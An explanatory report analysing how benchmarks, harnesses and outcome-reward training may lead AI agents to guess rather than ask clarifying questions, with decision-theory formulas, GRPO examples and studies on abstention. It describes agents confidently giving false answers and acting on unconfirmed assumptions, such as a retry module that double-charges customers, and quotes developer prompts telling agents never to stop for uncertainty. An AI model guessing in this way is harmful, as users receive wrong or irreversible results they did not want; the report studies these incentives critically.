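# How training and benchmarks make AI agents guess instead of asking

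## When an agent should ask, and what makes asking costly

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it take actions, such as opening files, querying databases, running programs and sending messages, to finish a task that a user has described in ordinary words. The description often leaves something out. Suppose a user gives an agent access to a motor-racing database and asks how many quick pit stops there were last season. The database lists the length of every stop, but the agent can't tell from the database or the request how short a stop must be to count as quick. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks with gaps like this one.

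The agent can guess by picking a threshold, say 25 seconds, and reporting one number. It can hedge by reporting the counts for 20, 25 and 30 seconds. Or it can ask the user a clarifying question and wait for the answer. Hedging works tolerably for a count, although the user has to know which of the three numbers to use. It works badly for actions. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to "book a flight to London". The agent cannot sensibly book one flight for each budget the user might have in mind, so in practice it has to either guess or ask.

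A request is underspecified when something the agent needs to do what the user wants is missing or open to several readings. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes gaps in the goal, the context and the constraints. In one task, the goal is unclear because the user asks for "a suitable summary" of a file, where the full version called for a line count. A sales-report task lacks context because it no longer names the authoritative source of the figures. A scheduling task lacks a constraint because it omits the rule that put certain material off limits. Such gaps are not rare. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 coding sessions and found that 56 of the opening instructions left out a requirement that later proved necessary.

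### Models, harnesses, graders and training

The model in an agent produces text, including the commands it proposes to run. The software around it, the harness, supplies the model's context, runs its tools and determines what happens when it asks something. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, points out that any test of an agent tests the harness and model together. This matters especially for questions, because a question may end the run if the harness has no way to put it to the user. Trinh and colleagues note that the coding agent Claude Code has a dedicated tool for questioning the user, and that its competitors Codex and Cursor have interactive modes.

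A grader turns the agent's output into a score. It can be a program that runs tests on the finished code, a second model that applies written criteria, or a person. Some graders check only the final result, while others also check the steps the agent took. In a single-turn evaluation, the simplest kind, the agent gets one prompt and gives one reply, and the grader scores only that reply.

Graders also matter in training. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled habit of helping anyone. Further training shapes its behaviour. In one common form, people or other models compare replies to the same prompt, and training makes replies of the preferred kind more likely. These comparisons are called preference ratings, and the best-known method that uses them is reinforcement learning from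 human feedback (RLHF). In another form, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a pass. The reward for passing is called an outcome reward. In either form, if replies that ask questions tend to score worse, the model will learn to ask less, even without an explicit rule about questions.

### The ask-or-guess rule

Whether a question is worth asking depends on four quantities. Let a correct result be worth 1 to the user. Write p for the chance that a guess succeeds and s for the chance of success once the user has answered. Write c for the real cost of the question, meaning the user's time and effort and the delay, and L for the loss from a wrong result. If the agent guesses, the user can expect

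p − (1 − p)L,

and if it asks,

s − (1 − s)L − c.

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that asking is better when

(s − p)(1 + L) > c.

Suppose p = 0.6 and s = 0.95, which are illustrative values, not measurements. If a wrong result does no damage beyond the missing success (L = 0), guessing is worth 0.60 and asking is worth 0.95 before subtracting the burden of the question. The user gains from asking if that burden is below 0.35. If a wrong result does damage equal to three successes (L = 3), guessing is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which is worse than doing nothing. Asking is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8, again before subtracting the burden. The user now gains from asking if the burden is below 1.4, four times the earlier limit, although the agent is no less certain.

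By the same inequality, the agent should go ahead without asking when its confidence is above s − c/(1 + L). With c at 0.1, this threshold is 0.85 when errors carry no extra loss and 0.925 when L = 3. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz derived thresholds of this kind for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to make calendar appointments. LookOut was to do nothing if the user seemed unlikely to want an appointment, go ahead if the user seemed very likely to want one, and ask in between. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the underlying theory, which values information by the decisions it improves, to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

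The quantity p is the chance that the guess succeeds, which can be high even when the agent has little idea what the user meant. If every plausible reading of a request leads to the same action, the answer changes nothing, so s equals p and the question is worthless no matter how ambiguous the wording is. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures a question's value using optimisation problems, where a solver can compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision.

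An agent can also raise p by searching the project instead of asking the user. In the sessions Liu and colleagues studied, users later added useful requirements, and the agent could have inferred 52% of these from the project itself. In their running example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice. An agent that reads the logs first can avoid the error without asking. The pit stops are different, since no search will reveal what the user means by "quick". For the rule to work, p has to be the chance of success after a reasonable search, with the time and effort of a long search counted against it.

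L depends heavily on whether anyone notices the mistake. When Huang and colleagues removed the constraints in their tasks or made them vague, agents' completion rate was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with full instructions, but their rate of compliance with the intended constraints was 73 points lower. A user who checks only that the work is finished would miss most of those violations.

Sometimes the user can spot an error at once and easily correct it. L can then fall below zero, because even a wrong guess leads to a good result. If a corrected result is worth 0.9, then L = −0.9, and with p and s as before, the question is worth at most 0.035. Almost any real burden from asking outweighs that, so it is better to act first and accept a correction. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found this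 pattern in an assistant that estimates both values before choosing. When simulated users could correct its answers, it asked fewer questions, and it also needed fewer questions and corrections in total.

The rule considers one question at a time, so it can fail when a task requires several answers. Each task from Trinh and colleagues contains three to five separate gaps, and the agent must fill all of them to pass. They kept only tasks that reference models passed at most 5% of the time without help, and that at least one model passed close to 90% of the time with every answer supplied. On a task with four gaps, the first answer alone is worth almost nothing, while all four together are worth about 0.85. An agent that weighed each question separately would never start asking. It has to compare the value of all four answers with their total cost, and ask if the questions cost less than about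 0.21 each.

### Real and artificial cost

The real cost c falls on the user, and it is not always small. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* divides it into interruption and delay. A question that may take someone ten seconds to answer at their desk can hold up an overnight job until morning. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) used the length of a reply to estimate the effort it demands from the user. By this measure, replies asking up to three questions took less effort on average than direct answers or hedges. But length reflects only the effort of reading, and leaves out the work of answering and the wait. Trinh and colleagues also remark that an agent asking fifty questions per task would be slower than doing the job by hand. An agent is over-asking when the answers are worth less than c, so it is sometimes right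 to guess.

An agent's score need not follow the user's costs and benefits. Keep p = 0.6, s = 0.95 and L = 0, and let the question cost the user 0.05. For the user, asking turns a result worth 0.60 into one worth 0.90. Now put the same agent into a test where nobody replies and an unfinished task scores zero. The guess still earns 0.60 on average. The question, if the agent stops to wait for an answer, earns nothing. The 0.90 that it was worth to the user has disappeared from the score, and this loss is the artificial cost of asking: what the agent forfeits by asking, beyond the real cost, because of how developers train or test it. With an artificial cost a, an agent that maximises its score asks only when

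(s − p)(1 + L) > c + a.

In this test, a is 0.90 and c + a is 0.95, which equals s. Asking is therefore never better than guessing, and guessing is better whenever p is above zero, even if p is only 0.01.

Pass-or-fail scoring also distorts the choice between asking and guessing, because it leaves out the penalty for being wrong. If a harmful result and an unfinished one both score zero, then L is zero in the score, whatever it is for the user. A question worth 1.4 to the user can then add at most 0.35 to the score. This missing penalty is easy to confuse with an artificial cost of asking, but it would remain even if every question received a prompt and truthful reply.

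This report tests the claim that three common practices artificially discourage agents from asking, so that they guess more than they should. Developers evaluate agents on tasks where nobody can answer questions, reward them in training for finished answers, and train them on ratings of single replies. In those ratings, people judge a question against an attempted answer without seeing what the question would have led to. Herlihy and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that a person judging one reply may find a wrong or long-winded attempt more helpful than a question.

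Trinh and colleagues criticise benchmarks for giving a lucky guess the same score as a choice the agent had confirmed with the user. When the guess is right, though, the user is about equally well served. Over many tasks, the guesses in the example above would be right 60% of the time and the confirmed choices 95%, so even grading on results alone would favour asking, provided that the tasks contain gaps and somebody answers. The harm comes more from tasks that have no gaps, or nobody to answer, than from the equal scores.

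Similarly, a newcomer at a firm who does not know what "quick" means there may pick a number instead of asking, to avoid looking ignorant. Asking would take only half a minute, but it could hurt their standing with colleagues. If the claim is right, an agent guesses for a similar reason, because asking could lower its score.

Even if these training and benchmark practices exist, the guessing could have another source. An agent that puts its chance of success at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6 has no reason to ask, even if asking carries no penalty. Trinh and colleagues report that in some of their failed runs, the agent confidently held a false belief and showed no sign of having noticed a gap in its information. Agents also do sometimes ask. Claude Code stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software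 development but barely exist anywhere else*, a press report on a study by Anthropic. A high count of guesses therefore can't establish that these practices cause the guessing. A better test is whether agents ask more when the artificial penalty for asking is reduced while the tasks and the quality of the answers stay the same.

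## Benchmarks that give a question no reply and no credit

SWE-bench is one of the best-known tests of coding agents. Its 2,294 tasks come from problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss their code. The agent gets a report and a copy of the project, and has to write a patch, a set of code changes that fixes the problem. The grader then runs unit tests, short programs that check whether the code does what it should. A patch that passes earns the point. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) notes that this grading treats a wrong patch the same as a reply that admits uncertainty.

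### What happens to a question

Suppose a user reports that a function mishandles empty dates. The agent finds the function, but neither the report nor the code shows whether an empty date should produce a blank or an error message. The hidden tests accept only one of the two. The agent asks the user which behaviour they want.

The harness determines what happens when an agent asks a question. OpenHands' *Evaluation Harness*, a guide to testing agents with the open-source OpenHands software, describes a harness that runs the agent's commands and returns their output. When the agent sends a message instead, the harness calls a function that stands in for the user. The function that the guide prints for SWE-bench returns a fixed text, whatever the message asked. The text tells the agent to carry on with whatever approach it thinks suitable and adds, in capitals, "YOU SHOULD NEVER ASK FOR HUMAN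 HELP." If the agent keeps sending messages, the text also includes a command for giving up. The run continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on the number of steps, and the grader then tests whatever code is there.

A simpler harness may have no stand-in and treat any message without a command as the end of the run. But some benchmarks include a simulated user that has the missing facts. In tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer, and the grader checks the state of the company's database after the conversation. *SWE Interact*, a version of SWE-bench for OpenHands, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the user.

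With the earlier figures, a 0.6 chance that a guess succeeds and a 0.95 chance once the user has answered, these arrangements lead to very different scores:

| What the harness does with the question | Average score for guessing | Average score for asking |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the run | 0.60 | 0 |
| Sends a fixed reply and continues | 0.60 | Slightly under 0.60 |
| Supplies a truthful answer | 0.60 | 0.95 |

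If the question ends the run, the agent loses the entire 0.95, as if asking carried a penalty equal to the full value of the task. With the fixed reply, the agent misses the 0.35 that a real answer would have added, but it can still guess afterwards, having lost only a step or two. An agent that maximised its score under the fixed reply would therefore gain nothing by asking and lose almost nothing.

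The grader gives equal credit to a lucky guess and a confirmed choice in all three rows, so the differences in the last column come entirely from the harness.

### Why guessing is the best strategy in an exam

The best-known argument that benchmarks reward guessing is about models that should say "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) set out to explain why models confidently state plausible falsehoods. A later version of the paper was published in *Nature* in 2026. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

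Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model whose best guess has probability p of being right can expect p points from guessing and 0 from abstaining, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is better whatever the model believes about which answers the grader will accept, because at least one plausible answer must have some chance of earning the point.

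Giving no credit for declining to answer can distort comparisons between models. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly everything and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead by 4.6 points, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right would give o4-mini a score of about −56 and GPT-5-mini about −5.

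Kalai and colleagues checked how common this kind of grading is by reviewing ten evaluations from four prominent leaderboards, which are public rankings of models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included multiple-choice exams such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of mathematics problems, SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions from dozens of fields. In the tenth, WildBench, a model marks replies to real users' chats on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues conclude that even WildBench may reward a partly false answer over an admission of ignorance.

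This survey's nine-out-of-ten result is weaker evidence about agents than it sounds. SWE-bench is the only one of the ten benchmarks that has the model work through a task with tools. Most of the others use exam questions, which usually need no clarification, so giving no credit for a clarifying question does little harm. The four leaderboards are also a selection of influential ones from around mid-2025, and one of them stopped updating that year. The survey does show that right-or-wrong grading was standard in the tests that got the most attention.

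### A question is not an "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues list requests for clarification among the replies that get no credit under right-or-wrong grading. That is correct for a single-turn test, where the clarifying question is all the grader sees. If the test continues after the reply, "I don't know" only spares the user a wrong result, so it is worth nothing when wrong results do no harm. A clarifying question can lead to a right result, so in the example it is worth up to 0.35 to the user even then.

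Under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" can never score higher than a guess, so the scoring has to change, for example by deducting points for errors. But asking a question can lead to a higher score than guessing under the existing scoring if the benchmark provides somebody to answer it.

Deducting points for wrong results would teach an agent when to stop, but without replies to its questions, it wouldn't learn what to ask. If the benchmark deducted three points for a wrong result, as in the earlier example, the agent would do better to stop and take zero than to guess. But it would get the same zero for a precise question about empty dates as for a bare refusal.

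In 2025 Kalai and colleagues gave the example of an underspecified request in which a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Under their account of how errors arise, whether a reply is an error depends only on the prompt and the reply, so this answer does not count as one. They suggest extending the account to cover hidden context. Their argument about grading already covers this case, because it allows for a model that is unsure which answers the grader will accept, such as one that cannot tell whether the grader means landlines or mobile phones. If the model gets one reply and no credit for asking, its best strategy is to pick the more likely meaning.

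### Instructions not to ask

The people running some agents tell them outright not to ask questions, so the agents don't have to infer this from scores. OpenHands says its automatic replies keep the agent's treatment consistent from run to run and stop it from waiting forever for a person who isn't there. These are good reasons to have an automatic reply, but a neutral message that nobody is available would work as well as an order never to ask.

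OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* gives similar instructions to developers who build products with the company's models. It recommends reminding agents to "please keep going until the user's query is completely resolved" before handing control back, and to use their tools rather than guess when they are unsure about the contents of files. A third, optional reminder is to plan before each step. According to OpenAI, the three together raised GPT-4.1's score on an internal run of SWE-bench Verified by close to 20%.

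OpenAI reports that gain for all three reminders together, so it doesn't show how much came from asking less. Elsewhere in the guide, OpenAI credits explicit planning with a 4% increase in the pass rate. An agent can also stop too early for reasons unrelated to questions, such as wrongly treating the task as finished.

In the longer prompt behind its best SWE-bench Verified result with GPT-4.1, OpenAI tells the agent that it already has everything it needs in the project folder, and adds, "I want you to fully solve this autonomously before coming back to me." That can be true for a benchmark task. But OpenAI also presents the general pattern as suitable for any agent task, and the claim is false when a real user has left out information the agent needs.

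The guide includes such a case. To demonstrate the prompt, OpenAI sends the agent a bug report containing little more than the word "Typerror". The model replies that this is "too vague for me to start debugging right away" and lists what it needs to know, including the exact error message and where it occurred. Then it starts searching the project folder instead of asking. This is a reasonable first move under the rule for asking, because the folder may contain the full error message. The printed example ends there, so it doesn't show what the agent would have done if it had found nothing.

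OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* offers developers who want fewer clarifying questions an optional block of text that includes the line "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". OpenAI's *GPT-5 for coding cheatsheet* justifies this by saying the agent can always adjust later, so it should choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and record the assumption for the user to see afterwards. This is sound advice when the user will notice a wrong assumption and can easily undo it, but bad advice for an agent that sends emails or charges customers' cards.

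OpenAI's later guidance leaves more room for questions. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers of customer-facing products to define when the assistant should ask and when it should assume. OpenAI also advises developers to specify when coding agents should continue and when they should ask for help. The sample instructions in *Using GPT-6.2* still tell the agent to keep working, but to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them openly. They let it stop for clarification if the scope of the task changes significantly, it is blocked, the user has to make a decision, or the next action is destructive or irreversible.

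The same page describes an optional tool that lets the agent send the user a question and keep working on anything that doesn't depend on the answer, so asking delays less of the work.

These instructions make it harder to blame training for guessing. An agent that guesses after its developer has told it not to ask is following instructions, and it might behave differently under another prompt. The instructions also suggest that, without them, at least some models hand tasks back more often than developers would like. OpenAI notes that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. That behavior is hard to reconcile with the idea that training has taught models never to stop, although waiting for permission to take an obvious step is different from asking for a missing fact.

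### How a score can change a model

Running a benchmark does not change the model, and the result shapes the model's behaviour only if someone acts on it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Why language models hallucinate* that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, although most evaluations encourage guessing.

Developers can use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model or between training methods. Kalai and colleagues claim that developers in effect optimise for scores throughout development, including in their choice of data and algorithms. The claim deserves some weight because it comes from people who worked at a leading developer, but they cite nothing to support it.

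One experiment does show that an incentive to guess exists. Researchers tested a simple method for reducing false answers, in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On SimpleQA, the method reduced errors in all four models they tried, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 37% to 34% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers deducted a point for each wrong answer, the method improved all four scores. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. The experiment doesn't show that any developer did so, and it concerns abstaining, not asking.

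Developers have a reason to care about particular benchmarks because they publicize their scores. Kalai and colleagues note that Google published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on SWE-bench, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, among others, and that OpenAI has published results on several of the same tests. OpenAI also opens its advice on GPT-4.1 agents by saying that the model solved 55% of SWE-bench Verified. A developer that advertises a score clearly wants it to be high, but it is much harder to find out what the developer gave up to raise it.

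The GPT-4.1 guide shows that a benchmark can also influence agents in use more directly, without any training. OpenAI found that a set of instructions raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, so it urged developers to put such instructions at the start of every agent prompt. An agent prompted this way would be less likely to return to the user, partly because of a result on tasks where returning to the user could not help.

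The remaining possibility is that developers train models on tasks built like the benchmarks. If nobody answers questions in those tasks either, asking would lower the reward and training would directly discourage it. OpenAI says in its guide that it emphasised a diverse range of agent problem-solving examples when training GPT-4.1, but it doesn't specify whether anyone answered questions in them. The claim that benchmarks have made agents guess depends most on whether developers train models this way, which the benchmark documentation cannot establish.

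### The case for complete tasks

One good reason to build tests in which the agent doesn't need to ask is that failures are easier to interpret. An agent that fails a task with missing information may not have noticed the gap, may have noticed but asked badly, or may have been unable to do the work anyway. A complete task rules out the first two explanations. Even a benchmark about asking needs complete tasks for comparison. Trinh and colleagues could tell that their tasks tested the use of questions only because they had also run models with every answer supplied.

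Complete tasks also make comparisons fairer. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, designed a study of coding agents to give them a fair chance of finishing on their own. It picked problem reports for which the programmer who wrote the original fix had also written unit tests, and it prepared a working copy of each project so that agents could start at once, as maintainers could. Otherwise, an agent might have failed because it lacked software that a maintainer would already have had. The comparison with maintainers is still imperfect, because a maintainer can usually write to the person who reported the problem.

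A simulated user may misunderstand a question, give different answers to two agents that asked the same thing, or reveal part of the solution. An agent could then gain points by extracting hints rather than by doing better work. *SWE Interact* sets the randomness of its simulated user to zero, which makes the answers more uniform but not necessarily more accurate. It also relies on one commercial model, so results from before and after a change to that model would not be comparable. Fixed replies avoid these problems and cost less to run, which matters when a benchmark has thousands of tasks.

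These arguments justify using fully specified tasks to measure how well an agent works once it knows what the user wants. But an agent that ranks higher on those tasks can rank lower when requests have gaps, so the arguments don't justify using the same score to choose an agent for people who make such requests.

A benchmark that ends the run at any question can rank two equally skilled agents in the wrong order for users. In a hypothetical example, both agents succeed 95% of the time when they have full information. One never asks questions, while the other asks whenever information is missing and also asks a needless question in 5% of complete tasks. If the benchmark contains only complete tasks, the agent that never asks scores 95% and the other about 90%. In real use, suppose 30% of requests have a gap, a guess succeeds 60% of the time, and each question subtracts 0.05 from the value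 of a task, where a success is worth 1. The agent that never asks is then worth 0.845 per task, and the one that asks about 0.93. With the other figures unchanged, the agent that asks is the better choice for users once about 1% of requests have a gap.

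## Reinforcement learning on finished answers

A training reward changes the model directly, unlike a benchmark score, so it could unintentionally discourage the model from asking questions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's results. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In the simplest form of the reward, described in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the program compares the model's final answer with a stored one and awards 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

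### One group of eight attempts

Each round of training uses different tasks, and the model attempts each task several times. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. A grader gives each attempt a reward, and the training algorithm then makes the words in the higher-reward attempts slightly more likely and the words in the lower-reward ones slightly less likely.

A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), judges each attempt against the others on the same task. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around the mean:

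relative score = (reward − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at counting last season's quick pit stops. In seven, it guesses a threshold, and four guesses are right. In the eighth, it asks what counts as quick, nobody replies, and the run ends. The four right guesses each earn a reward of 1 and the other attempts earn 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives a right guess a score of +1, and a wrong guess or the question a score of −1. The seven guesses average about +0.14, so this round makes guessing a little more likely and asking less likely.

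Now suppose the user answers the question and the attempt passes. Five attempts then earn 1, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484.

| Attempt | Relative score if nobody answers | Relative score if the user answers and the task passes |
|---|---|---|
| Right guess (four) | +1 | +0.77 |
| Wrong guess (three) | −1 | −1.29 |
| Average of the seven guesses | +0.14 | −0.11 |
| Question (one) | −1 | +0.77 |

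The question scores no higher than a right guess, but higher than the average guess, because three of the guesses failed. The grader is the same in both columns. If the harness instead sends a fixed reply, asking barely changes the chance of a pass, so training doesn't consistently make questions more or less common.

GRPO gives every word in an attempt the same relative score, as Li, Wu and Meng (2026) explain in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*. If an agent asks a good question and then makes an unrelated mistake, training makes both less likely. It also makes a pointless question more likely if the attempt passes anyway. These accidents tend to cancel out over many attempts, but that takes longer when the model seldom asks. Li and colleagues also penalise the model for drifting far from a frozen copy of its starting version, a common precaution that makes it harder for the model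 to learn new habits.

### Why rare questions can stay rare

Let q be the chance that the model asks in any one attempt. With p and s as before, for the chances of success after a guess and after an answer, the average reward is

qs + (1 − q)p.

Training can raise this average by shifting the odds of asking, q/(1 − q). For a small change in the logarithm of those odds, the average reward changes at the rate

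q(1 − q)(s − p).

The last factor is the benefit of asking, and q(1 − q) reflects how often the model tries both options. With p = 0.6 and s = 0.95, the rate is about 0.088 for a model that asks half the time and about 0.0035 for one that asks 1% of the time. Both models benefit equally from a question, but the rate is about 25 times lower for the second. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the steps, but it can't make up for missing questions.

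If a model asks a question in 10% of its attempts, 43% of groups of eight attempts will contain no question. If it asks in only 1%, that share rises to 92%. In those groups, the algorithm can only compare guesses with each other. If a model stopped asking during training in which nobody answered, it might therefore be slow to start again after the developer added a helpful user.

The push against asking weakens as questions become rare, so the chance of asking need not fall to zero. A rare success can also have a large effect, but the difficulty is getting the agent to ask at all. For example, if seven guesses fail and the only question leads to a pass, the question gets a relative score of about +2.65.

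This is much harder when a task has several gaps. Trinh and colleagues' tasks require three to five answers. If a model had an independent 10% chance of asking each of four necessary questions, it would ask all four in only one attempt in 10,000. If its guesses passed 5% of the time, all eight attempts would fail in about two thirds of the groups that contained only guesses. When all eight failed, every relative score would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the task.

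In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model stopped asking questions that had been useful. The agent has to work out which object a user means, and it gets answers to its questions. It kept asking in every GRPO run, but in one run it stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training dialogues. By the end of that run, it answered after a single question in 84% of the dialogues that called for two or three. Asking questions lowered the agent's reward somewhat, which may have contributed to the change. But the other runs used the same reward and didn't show the same collapse, so chance must have played a part.

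### Abstaining before and after training

Much of the before-and-after evidence on outcome rewards concerns abstaining, where a model declines to give a definite answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, compares the reward for an attempt with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of with the rewards for a group of attempts. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

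After this training, all four models declined unanswerable questions less often, even though they still had explicit permission to say "I don't know". On a set of word problems that people had labelled as unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% before training and 8% after. The other three models declined 1% or fewer after training.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in *AbstentionBench*, a test built from 20 sets of questions. They used Tülu 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, to isolate the last stage, which used outcome rewards on mathematics and on instructions that a program could check. Across this stage, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained fell from 53% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion-parameter version. These changes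 are small, and the model that classified the replies agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. Average accuracy rose by one point in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one, so this stage may have been too light to change much.

The headline result of *AbstentionBench*, based on two comparisons, is that reasoning models abstained an average of 24 percentage points less often than the models they were made from. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on 46% of the unanswerable questions, against 66% for the original Llama model, and s1.1 abstained on 43%, against 71% for the original Qwen model. But developers trained both reasoning models to imitate worked solutions from other models, not through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have given those other models a habit of always answering, which R1 Distill and s1.1 then copied, but these comparisons can't establish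 that.

These models' reasoning often contained expressions of doubt even when the final answer was definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally recognize that a problem has no solution and still fail to decline. Some of the failure therefore seems to lie in how the models respond to a gap they have detected.

None of these figures measures how often models ask clarifying questions. Kirichenko and colleagues count a clarifying question as one form of abstaining. In their example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model would get credit for abstaining whether it asked for the weight or simply said it couldn't answer. Shi and colleagues count only the exact phrase "I don't know", so their test would count a model that asked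 for the missing number as having failed to decline.

The results on abstaining are most relevant to training in which nobody answers the agent's questions. In that setting, a question and an "I don't know" both earn zero, so a reward that eliminates one should tend to eliminate the other. Even then, a change learned on mathematics problems might not transfer to a coding agent with a dedicated tool for asking questions. If somebody does answer, the two responses are no longer comparable, because only the question can lead to a pass.

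### Asking when somebody answers

Li and colleagues tested whether an outcome reward alone teaches a model to ask. They used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents in which 16% of the questions are ambiguous. One asks for the amount of an operating loss carryforward without specifying a year, when the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate about 1,300 conversations that included clarifying questions. They then trained it with GRPO, with GPT-4o playing a user who knew which reading was right.

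After the imitation stage, the model asked for clarification on none of the ambiguous test questions. After GRPO with a reward only for the final answer, it asked for clarification on 8.7% of the ambiguous questions and 3.5% of the clear ones. The outcome reward made the model ask more often, especially where asking was useful, so such rewards don't always suppress clarifying questions.

The model still answered more than nine in ten ambiguous questions without asking for clarification, although GPT-4o was available to help. When Li and colleagues also rewarded the clarifying questions themselves, the rate of asking rose to 87.3%. The final answers' score for overlap with the correct answers rose too, from 0.683 to 0.795. The first model had been trained to maximise this same score, so it could have earned more reward by asking more often, but the training did not teach it to do so.

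One possible explanation is that the model asked too few questions during training to learn from them. Training ran for at most 300 updates, with batches of 32 and five attempts per prompt. If each batch held 32 prompts, the model made about 7,700 attempts at ambiguous questions. If the model initially asked for clarification in 1% of those attempts and that rate didn't change, training would have had only about 77 instances of asking to learn from. This is a conjecture, because Li and colleagues don't report how often the model asked early in the outcome-only run. They also ran each version only once, and their setup included a penalty for malformed questions. If the penalty applied in the outcome-only run, it could have discouraged the model's early attempts to ask.

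In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on agent tasks. They rewrote precise instructions as vague ones and gave the agent a tool for questioning a simulated user who had seen the original instructions. They built the agent on Seed-OSS-36B, a 36-billion-parameter model, and trained it with groups of eight attempts. In one version, they rewarded the agent only for succeeding at the task.

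That version's score for finding which functions in a program needed changing rose from 38.6 to 56.8, but its score for interaction with the user fell slightly, from 43.7 to 42.5. On research questions that required searching a collection of documents, the task score rose from 18.2 to 25.5 and the interaction score from 37.6 to 39.6.

The interaction score is the share of sessions that demanded little effort from the user. A session fails if the agent asks something the user can't readily answer, or if it gives a wrong answer without asking anything. Fewer wrong answers should therefore raise the score on their own. The score stayed flat on the programming tasks, which suggests that something else got worse. The agent may have asked fewer questions or less useful ones. It didn't stop asking altogether, because Sun and colleagues also report how well this version respected users' preferences,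 and they calculate that figure only from sessions with at least one question.

These two experiments make a strong version of the incentive claim hard to defend, because an outcome reward didn't eliminate questions in either one when the user answered them. But the reward was a poor way to teach agents to ask, which supports the doubt Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) express in *SpeakRL* about whether simple outcome rewards can consistently produce useful questions.

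### The reward or the choice of tasks

Shi and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment that changed the problems but kept the reward rule. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini had made by changes such as deleting or blurring a necessary fact. In both versions, a right answer to a solvable problem earned 1, "I don't know" in reply to an unanswerable problem earned 1, and everything else earned 0. On the same word problems as before, the models declined this often after training:

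| Model | Trained on solvable problems only | Trained with 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% |

The smallest model didn't decline most unanswerable problems until they made up 30% of the mixture. It may have needed that many because it almost never produced "I don't know" by chance, which left few opportunities for the phrase to earn a reward, but Shi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

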